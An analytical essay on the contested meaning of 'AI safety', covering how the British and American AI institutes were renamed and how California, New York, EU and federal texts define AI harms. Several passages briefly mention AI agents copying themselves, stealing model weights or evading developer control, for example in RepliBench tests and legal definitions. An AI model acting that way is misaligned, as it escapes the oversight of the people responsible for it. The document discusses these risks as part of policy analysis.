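Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff draw the most precise distinction in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, institutions or the environment, even when its inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain. They define AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Habli also distinguishes safety from security by intent.

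Lin, Sun and Shroff argue that the two problems need different tools. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs, he knows noise has changed something. A checksum won't reveal changes made by an enemy, Eve, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. Alice needs to add a code that depends on a secret key shared only with Bob, so that he can detect Eve's changes.

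Making a self-driving car cope with a sudden downpour means testing it in rain, while keeping hackers away from its brakes means working out what an intelligent opponent would try next. Separate names for these two jobs help an employer hire for both and help a funder notice if it has paid for only one.

Many incidents fall on both sides of the line, however, and some fall on neither:

| Case | Unintended harm? | Deliberate attack on the system? |
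|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car misjudges the road in a downpour | Yes | No |
| A hacker takes over a car and crashes it | Not from the hacker's point of view | Yes |
| A criminal exploits a model's known bias to spread disinformation | The bias is unintended, but its use is deliberate | Yes, if exploiting a flaw counts as an attack |
| A user asks a chatbot for malicious code, and it simply complies | It depends on what the user wants | Only if asking counts as an attack |
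| A bank deliberately uses working software to reject black applicants | No | No |
| AI agents break into another company's computers | Yes, if no person wanted it | Yes, but the attacker is an AI system |

Lin, Sun and Shroff themselves say that safety and security overlap, since a security breach can cause a safety failure, as when hackers crash a car, and a safety flaw can give attackers an opening. They also find that the two goals can conflict, because publishing how a model works helps people find its faults but also shows attackers where it is weak.

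Their distinction is less clear for chatbots. They class avoiding inherently harmful instructions as safety, and preventing people from using a chatbot to write malicious code as security. The same refusal could therefore count as either, depending on the user's intent, which a chatbot often can't determine.

The bank example shows a bigger gap in the definitions. The bank's discrimination is intentional, so it isn't a safety failure under their definition, and nobody has attacked the software, so it isn't a security failure. A government that uses a reliable system to track dissidents also falls outside both definitions. People who worry about the powerful misusing AI would need a third word.

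The last row is the hardest to classify by intent. If an AI system plans an attack that no human intended, it still behaves like an enemy. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the danger of AI agents attacking the computers that run them under "security", though that danger is also central to the catastrophe use of "safety".

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) instead defines safety as the overall goal of preventing unacceptable outcomes, and security as protection against adversaries, which serves that goal. Under these definitions, a hijacked car is a safety failure with a security cause, so nobody has to choose one label. This handles mixed cases better, but it makes "safety" the broad word again.

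### What a vague word can win

Politicians have a reason to avoid exact words. The American journalist Walter Lippmann observed that people can unite behind an abstract word because each imagines it means what they want, and that they discover their disagreement after they have won. Alexis de Tocqueville compared such words to a box with a false bottom, whose contents someone can change unnoticed.

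As an invented example, suppose 30% of a legislature's members want only to control superintelligence, 25% want only to end biased lending, 15% want both, and 30% want neither. A bill to promote "AI safety" that doesn't define the term wins the votes of everyone who wants at least one of these goals, or 70%. A bill to control superintelligence gets 45% and a bill to end biased lending gets 40%, so both fail.

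Support from 70% is enough to pass a law and create an agency, but it doesn't settle what the agency will do. Suppose its director decides that "safety" means goal A. The 25% who wanted only fair lending have then helped create an agency they have no use for. If they abstain at the next budget vote, the agency survives by 45 to 30. If they resent paying for it and vote against it, it loses by 55 to 45. If the director had chosen goal B instead, the agency could lose by 60 to 40.

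If the agency pursued both goals, its supporters might not have needed a vague word, because they could have named both goals in the bill and traded votes. The 15% who want both would support it, and so would some share *t* of the 55% who want only one. The bill passes if 15 + 55*t* is more than 50, so *t* must be above about 64%. The vague word is most useful when a smaller share of those members would knowingly accept the bargain, which is also when the coalition is most likely to break up afterwards.

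Whether separate words would work better depends on how many people want both goals, and for some pairs of goals the number is much higher than 15%. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, 78% preferred mandatory safety and security standards, while 8% preferred no regulation. The question said the standards would include guardrails to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and to stop AI from evading human control, so naming both dangers evidently didn't drive away most voters. But the question didn't mention biased lending, and voters can support two goals in an online survey without giving anything up, whereas legislators have to fund them.

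### When is it worth switching?

Even a better word can fail because nobody wants to use it first. For example, a researcher who now says "AI safety" might consider switching to a more exact name. Keeping the old name is the baseline, with a value of zero. If she switches, each listener who understands the new name brings her a gain *b*, since they now know which problem she means. Each listener who doesn't understand it brings her a loss *c*, perhaps because a grant committee puts her application aside.

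If *p* is the share of listeners who understand, her average result from switching is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, more than 75% of her listeners must understand. If exactly 75 out of 100 do, she gains 75 and loses 75 (25 × 3). If only 60 do, she gains 60 and loses 120.

Hardly anyone understands a new name, so each researcher is better off waiting for others to use it first. As a result, they may all keep an old name that they would gladly drop if everyone else did.

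A speaker can get around this problem by explaining the new name whenever she uses it, which makes misunderstanding less harmful. If *c* falls to 0.5, she needs only a third of her listeners to understand without help. The writer who put "(alignment)" after "notkilleveryoneism" did this. A new name is also easier to introduce at a specialist workshop than in a newspaper, because more of the audience already knows the subject. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing whether proposed definitions improve understanding among different audiences, which would let reformers estimate *p* before they try to persuade everyone else.

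The model leaves out two difficulties. Some people will understand "notkilleveryoneism" and still not take it seriously, so the name can be a disadvantage even when *p* is 100%. The gain *b* may also shrink as a name spreads and becomes less precise, as happened with "alignment".

### Old quarrels under new names

Researchers already use separate terms, "AI ethics" and "AI safety", for some of this work. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had taken a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that a few months earlier he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

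So having two names didn't end the conflict, and a distinguished computer scientist still confused the two. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger jokes about how this will look to historians. He says the ethics people think the safety people are the same as the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The accelerationists think the safety people are the same as the ethics people, and both groups hate the safety people for it. Clearer names might correct these mistakes, but they wouldn't reconcile people who understand each other's aims and dislike them.

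A new name can also need splitting later. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes "aimability" for getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. The distinction matters because a perfectly aimable AI would obey a dictator. Another post, *Don't call it AI alignment*, instead advises readers to "Just call it AI Safety". It argues that people should care about keeping control over AI, and that matching AI to human values is much less important.

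A group's opponents can also choose its name. When Yudkowsky's supporters gave up "AI safety" and few people adopted his replacement term, critics kept calling them "doomers", as in the title *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. More exact words can also be given other meanings, as Kamala Harris's use of "existential" showed.

Krueger says that attacks on "AI safety" led some people to rebrand their work as "AI security". But Gekker and colleagues point out that "AI security" also has at least two meanings. It can refer to protecting AI systems from cyberattack or to the effects of advanced AI on national security. An engineer who encrypts a model's weights and an official who wants to stay ahead of China could both say they work on AI security. Gekker and colleagues want a public glossary that records rival definitions, and warn that fixing the terms too early could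 suppress useful disagreement.

### Does the wording change people's minds?

No published experiment seems to have compared "AI safety" with a more exact name in otherwise identical questions. In the closest survey experiment, from 2019, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, asked 2,000 Americans whether people should manage the technology carefully, calling it "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots". The choice of words didn't change the answers. This is weak evidence about "safety", because none of those names implies danger or encourages approval.

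Other surveys change the policy or the danger along with the words. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of both Democrats and Republicans supported mandatory safety testing before release, while 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported national-security testing of the most capable models. The poll can't show whether "security" appeals more to Republicans or whether Democrats dislike the particular kind of testing proposed.

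*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. If this is right, giving the prevention of extinction its own name could lose it supporters who were attracted to AI safety by other issues.

That weakness may not be permanent. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recorded how focus groups in July and August 2026 reacted to messages about AI. Warnings from the heads of AI companies did not convince conservatives in the first round. In the second, the moderators replaced those warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, and people found catastrophic risks, which had sounded like science fiction, much more believable.

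The focus groups also suggest that discussing specific measures could avoid the dispute over names. Conservative participants were warier of "more regulation" than of specific measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents or to have a way to switch AI off in a crisis. In the first round, people supported the proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. However, focus groups are small and can't measure national opinion.

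### Languages with one word for both

Safety and security are easy to separate in English because it already has a word for each. The Center for AI Policy notes that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both, including in discussions of AI, and the German *Sicherheit* does too. When a Chinese official speaks of AI *anquan*, an English translator has to choose one meaning, which may suggest that the official is worried about accidents or about enemies when the original left this open. The change from "AI Safety Institute" to "AI Security Institute" could disappear when translated into Chinese or German.

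Speakers of these languages can still distinguish safety from security by adding a word. German engineers say *funktionale Sicherheit* for keeping machines from failing dangerously and *Informationssicherheit* for protecting information. French has two words, but international bodies use *sécurité* for safety and *sûreté* for security in aviation, and the reverse in nuclear power.

Names that describe the harm are easier to translate. "Preventing human extinction" and "fair lending" mean much the same in Chinese or German as in English, so the division Yudkowsky wants would be clearer in translation than the one between safety and security. People could still argue about what an international agreement to "keep AI systems under human control" required, but translators would not have to decide whether it concerned accidents or attacks.

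## What changed when governments renamed their AI safety bodies?

In February 2025 the British government removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute. The American government did the same in June, and an international network of such institutes followed in December. The American government renamed its institute again in the autumn of 2026. If names affect policy, a body's work should change after its name does, and in the direction the new name suggests. If the work changed first, or a new government would have changed it anyway, the renaming didn't cause the change.

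### Britain chooses "security"

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance spoke in Paris, Britain's then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the institute's concern with serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also thought it matched what the public expected of such a body.

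Kyle told the committee that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". His department would deal with bias in other ways, including through a competition for methods of reducing discrimination. Under its old name, the institute had treated bias and AI's influence on democracy as safety issues, so Kyle was narrowing its remit to exclude much of the social harm it had counted under "AI safety".

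Kyle kept the main concern of people who use "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them. He had told Parliament that the institute's research on runaway machines would continue, though the word "security" alone might have suggested otherwise.

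In the UK government's press release announcing the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle also said, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change." Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, added that it had focused on security from the start. Yet the same release announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle's claim makes sense only if he meant that the existing work would continue alongside the new team's.

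The institute's output during the rest of 2025 mostly supports that reading. In April it published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for whether AI agents could copy themselves onto other computers. The tasks included obtaining computing power and stealing a model's weights. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Both concern the danger of losing control of AI. The fund is the better evidence, because work on *RepliBench* must have started before the renaming.

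Research on one of the older social concerns, AI's influence on democracy, also continued. In December 2025 *Science* published a study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them from the institute, on how well chatbots could change political opinions. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part. This research also fits under "security", since a hostile state could use a persuasive chatbot, whereas biased hiring software is harder to describe as a security problem.

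It is easier to tell from an institute's publications what it still does than what it has stopped doing. A researcher who would have studied discrimination there may have taken a job elsewhere, and no list of papers would show it. Changes in funding are easier to judge. Neither the letter nor the press release mentioned a budget cut, and in November 2026 the institute's annual budget was still about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

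### Washington chooses "standards and innovation"

On 3 June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), Lutnick complained that people had long used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security".

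Lutnick's complaint is puzzling, because he was removing the word "safety". In the same statement, he promised that AI systems would remain secure by the government's "national security standards". He gave no example of anything the institute had censored.

Many of the centre's new tasks resembled the old ones. It would make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The old institute and its British counterpart had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for biological and cyber abilities in late 2024. But Lutnick, unlike Kyle, did not mention the danger of losing control of AI, and the word "demonstrable" suggests he wanted less attention to dangers nobody had yet seen.

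Two other tasks had more to do with international competition. The centre would examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and "malign foreign influence". It would also defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, an unusual role for a body that tests products for danger.

In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that attackers could take over agents built on these models more easily than agents built on American ones, and that DeepSeek's models more often repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government. Three months after Lutnick's complaint about censorship, the centre was criticising a model for its political claims. People who use "AI safety" to cover social harms would call this problem misinformation, but the American government could treat it as a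 security problem because the misinformation was foreign.

After the renaming, Congress provided up to $10 million for the centre for the 2026 financial year, the same amount it had provided for the old institute in 2024. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a permanent basis in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal until Congress had a better idea of the cost.

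The unanimous vote shows that both parties could support government testing of AI under the heading "security". The bill might have won the same votes under "safety", but nobody offered the committee a version with the old name.

### The centre stops publishing its results

By 10 June 2026 the Trump administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models could do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes this to the Wall Street Journal, which cited several people familiar with the matter. The halt came a year after the first American renaming and more than three months before the second. The centre had the same name when it published its DeepSeek evaluation and when it stopped issuing such reports, so the name can't explain the halt.

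The government remained interested in testing. A month earlier, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the United States early access to unreleased models, according to a headline on the site that carried Hsiao's report. Officials would apparently learn more about the most advanced models, even as less information about them reached the public.

The security argument for secrecy is that a detailed report on how well a model helps with cyberattacks could show attackers which one to use. The safety tradition in other industries is more open. ABC News gives the example of car crash tests, whose results government researchers publish and use to set national standards. The American centre's name at the time contained neither "safety" nor "security", so a change from one word to the other does not explain the halt.

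The centre also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then took over as acting director. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna warned about the lack of a permanent leader and about gaps in the centre's assessment of Chinese models, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. That month Congress also asked about the missing reports. OpenAI, whose models the centre evaluates, had asked politicians to give the centre more money and support.

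### "Super Intelligence"

The centre's next name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Khanna was still using the old name on 13 August 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that on 29 September President Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST edited its main web page on AI the next day, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the centre's new name on 12 October.

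Trump's order almost certainly caused the name change. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the official reason for the order, that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The order doesn't fully explain the new name. Replacing only "AI" in the old name would have produced the Center for Super Intelligence Standards and Innovation, but somebody also rearranged the words, perhaps so that the abbreviation would still sound like CAISI.

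The word "safety" had disappeared from the centre's name more than a year before, so this renaming had nothing to do with it. It also did not give the centre a new responsibility for superintelligence in the usual sense, because Trump's term covers all artificial intelligence.

At about the same time, there was a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to the Reuters report, which relied on the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move. But Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, before it was renamed.

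In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. ABC News, which carried the story, reported that critics feared political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please AI companies. Others hoped the centre would gain influence and money from being closer to Trump. Both groups could be right, since the centre might become less independent as it gained influence.

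Outsiders who never see the centre's findings can't easily check whether anyone is altering them. The administration has also withheld key documents about its voluntary AI testing system. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it did so despite an agreement it reached in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

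The centre still publishes some material. In November it asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much a model's help improves a person's ability to do something, such as plan a cyberattack. The guide explains how to test for uplift, whereas the reports that the administration halted described how particular models had performed. The guide can help researchers, but the public won't learn from it whether a new model is dangerous.

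Journalists have kept using the word "safety" after both renamings. Reuters described CAISSI as a unit that evaluates models "for safety and capabilities", and the Associated Press headlined its story "Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House".

### A network for measurement

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates from November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

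The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. It doesn't mention any objection to the word "safety". A simpler reason may be that two members, Britain and the United States, no longer had an AI safety institute, so the old name was inaccurate.

"Measurement" and "evaluation" describe an activity rather than a goal. An American official can measure whether a Chinese model has hidden weaknesses, and a Japanese official can measure whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, without agreeing on what AI safety is. The new name may make a better boundary object than the old one, but it leaves out the question of how much risk is acceptable, which "safety" raises. Two institutes could agree on how often a model helps with a cyberattack and still disagree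 about whether a company should release it.

All ten members were still in the network when it changed its name. This is poor evidence that the neutral name kept them together, because all ten had also stayed while "safety" was in the name. The United States had remained for more than ten months under Trump, although his vice president had dismissed AI safety in Paris. American officials may have stayed because they expected the name to change, but nothing in the British announcement suggests this.

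Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, which called for safe AI, yet both remained in a network of "safety institutes". The word "safety" alone evidently did not deter them. The declaration also covered many other subjects, so they could have rejected it for reasons unrelated to safety.

Membership is a weak sign that the new wording helped, because it requires little of a government and members who disliked the network could have ignored it. A better sign would be members running more tests together afterwards, or sharing results they had previously kept to themselves. Some members evidently still saw value in the word "safety". Australia announced plans for its own AI Safety Institute in November 2025, shortly before the network dropped the word.

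### The name or the government?

New governments often change policies and names together, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. The renamings differ in how soon they followed a change of government:

| Renaming | Recent change of government? | Change in stated tasks | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, February 2025 | No, Kyle had been in office for seven months | Bias and free speech removed, a team on crime added | Research on loss of control continued |
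| United States, June 2025 | Yes, Trump had taken office in January | More about foreign AI and foreign regulation | Published tests of Chinese models |
| International network, December 2025 | Only in some member countries | From "safety" to measurement and evaluation | All ten members remained |
| United States, autumn 2026 | No | None in the order itself | Secrecy and White House involvement had already begun |

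The clearest change of purpose came with the American renaming of June 2025, which also followed a change of government most closely. Trump's officials chose the new name and the new tasks together. They could have told the institute's staff to examine Chinese models and oppose foreign regulation without changing the name "AI Safety Institute".

Britain is a better test because Kyle was the minister in charge both before and after the renaming. The government had changed in July 2024, after the institute was founded, but he kept the old name for seven months. When he changed it, the institute's stated remit narrowed, but much of its research went on as before. Even here, other things were happening at the same time. The Paris summit had just shown how much the American government disliked talk of safety, and Kyle was eager to present AI as a source of economic growth. On the day he renamed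 the institute, he also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

Changes in the technology make the comparison even harder. Kyle pointed to a clear rise over 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security. Such a rise would give any government a reason to spend more time on weapons and cyberattacks, whatever it called its institute.

A new name could also matter by keeping policy the same. If a government disliked the phrase "AI safety" enough to close any institute with that title, officials could save most of the institute's tests by renaming it. Somebody who looked only at the tests would wrongly conclude that the new name had made no difference. Lutnick may have used the new name in a similar way when he attacked the old approach but kept the work on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Nobody knows whether the Trump administration would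 otherwise have closed the institute.

Some effects may also take years to appear. The word "security" in an institute's name might discourage specialists in discrimination from applying and attract more former intelligence officers. Each new group of staff would then propose somewhat different research. Job application records from before and after the renaming could reveal this shift sooner than publications could.

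The renamings were probably not independent of each other. Britain and the United States both belong to the network, which dropped "safety" after they did, probably in part because of their decisions. The British institute did not abandon its old work when it lost the word, so renaming doesn't always have that result. But names could still have some effect. To test that, researchers would need to compare the renamed institutes with ones that kept "safety", such as those in Japan and Singapore. If those institutes also shifted their focus towards weapons and cyberattacks in 2025 and 2026, the new names were probably not the reason for the shift.

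## How do laws define what they regulate?

Lawmakers have mostly left "AI safety" undefined and instead defined something narrower, such as an incident that kills a certain number of people. A government institute can work for years without settling what "safety" means, but a law that fines companies has to be exact enough for them to tell whether they are breaking it.

### More than fifty people or a billion dollars

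California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of frontier models. It defines these as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk", and follow it.

The definition in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has three parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

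- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and from lawful activity by the federal government.

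This definition combines the catastrophe and security uses of "AI safety", though it covers harms far smaller than extinction, such as 51 serious injuries. It leaves out most of the social-harm use. The law firm Goodwin makes the same point in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), contrasting the law's target with bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

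SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state within 15 days, but it doesn't define "safety" by itself. It also plans a public computing cluster for AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", without defining those words. They don't need definitions there, because no company can be fined for failing to meet them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has "safety" in its title but doesn't define it either. The version the legislature first passed banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" to at least 100 people. The replacement text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, has no such ban and uses almost exactly California's definition of catastrophic risk. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

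The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York has already opened a registration site for developers, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, which takes effect in 2027.

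The ban that New York dropped would have forced courts to decide how much risk is unreasonable, which Habli considers the central question in any judgement about safety. New York and California now leave most of that decision to the companies. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but not how much of it is acceptable. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, the law sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks.

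### Europe's "systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act uses a much broader term, "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the European market. The impact may come from a model's wide reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. "Safety" is only one item on this list, so a European official can treat discrimination as a systemic risk without calling it a safety problem.

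The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count as systemic. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the act gave the European Commission power to fine the developers from August 2026.

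A company could hardly test a model for every possible effect on society. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 therefore lists four risks that developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the act. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

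Europe combines a broad legal term with a short working list of four items, three of which resemble California's. The fourth, manipulation, differs because a model could manipulate millions of people without killing anyone.

### Companions and children

California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, two weeks after he signed SB 53. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but not customer-service bots or most video game characters.

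The law took effect in January 2026. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a procedure for keeping its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the procedure must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

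California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The state regulated two kinds of danger in separate laws, without deciding which was really AI safety. One law mainly concerns AI safety in the sense of harmlessness, since most of its duties cover what a chatbot tells its user. In practice, the legislature split the subject much as Yudkowsky wanted, though it kept the word "safety" for some of the parts.

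### Truth as a term in a contract

The executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, has a different aim. It complains that an image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founding fathers, the kind of error that Vance had mocked in Paris. It sets two principles for any language model that a federal agency buys:

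- **Truth-seeking:** the model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model must not distort its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

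The order requires agencies to put the two principles into their contracts for language models. If a supplier breaks them and doesn't correct the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system. An accusation of censorship can therefore become a claim of breach of contract. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to update their purchasing rules by March 2026.

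Neither principle is defined numerically, and neutrality is at least as contested as safety. The order's only example of a dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and its objections include models that incorporate ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. People who use "AI safety" to cover social harms rely on both ideas to explain why lending software may treat black applicants unfairly. They might consider a chatbot that gave this explanation truthful, while the agency that bought it might consider it ideological.

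Two features limit the order's reach. A supplier can show compliance partly by disclosing the instructions it gives its model, so officials needn't judge every answer. The order also covers only what the government buys, and a company may sell a different model to everyone else. But a company that finds it cheaper to train one model for all its customers might apply the government's idea of neutrality to the public too. That should worry critics of censorship, since another president could put different principles into the same contracts.

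### An accord without definitions

On 29 September 2026, the day he told agencies to say "super intelligence", Trump signed a two-page accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

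The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord says turning its steps into law may make sense later, and that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Like the accord, the dates are voluntary, and there is no deadline for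 auditors to finish.

The internal team's job is to "monitor model safety". The accord partly clarifies this phrase by naming cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and by including a request that companies keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. "Safety" here again combines the security and catastrophe uses.

Accounts differ on what the auditor assesses. Mascellino writes that the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the question as whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A system that a company designed to spy on dissidents would pass the test Reuters describes. Under Mascellino's account, the result would depend on what the controls were for, which each company decides.

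In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step that leaves questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on the internet and society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. The accord's vague wording probably made it easier to sign. Musk and Amodei, who disagree about a good deal, can each interpret "model safety" in his own way without being fined.

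### Twenty deaths

Suppose a man asks a leading company's chatbot how to make a poisonous gas. The chatbot gives him expert instructions that he couldn't have found elsewhere, and he releases the gas in a crowded hall. Twenty people die, and nobody else is seriously hurt.

Under SB 53, the gas is a chemical weapon and the deaths come from a single incident, but too few people died, so the company probably doesn't have to report the attack as a critical safety incident. It would have to if another 31 people had been seriously injured. A lawyer might argue that a catastrophic risk did materialise because the gas could have killed more than 50 people, even though it killed fewer. The law's wording doesn't clearly settle this. Either way, the company had to plan for such attacks, and the state could penalise it for ignoring its own plan.

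The threshold of 50 people applies when someone uses a model to commit murder, but not when the model escapes its developer's control. California and New York both count any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury as a critical safety incident, so 20 deaths would qualify, and so would one broken arm. The theft of a model's weights also qualifies if a person is hurt as a result.

In a third version, 20 lonely people kill themselves over a year after long conversations with a companion chatbot. SB 53 wouldn't cover these deaths even if there were 2,000, because they are separate incidents and the chatbot did none of the three things the law lists. SB 243 was written for such cases.

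| Text | A man poisons 20 people with a chatbot's help | A model escapes control and kills 20 people | Twenty users of a companion chatbot kill themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not reportable, but the company must have planned for the risk | Reportable within 15 days | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | Reportable within 72 hours | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Reportable, since one death is enough | Reportable | Reportable if the chatbot led to the deaths |
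| SB 243 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the operator broke its duties |
| "Woke AI" order | Not covered, and the instructions were truthful | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2026 accord | A named risk, with no penalty | A named risk if the model hacked its way out, with no penalty | Not named |

The European row assumes that the deaths happened in the European Union and involved one of the most capable models.

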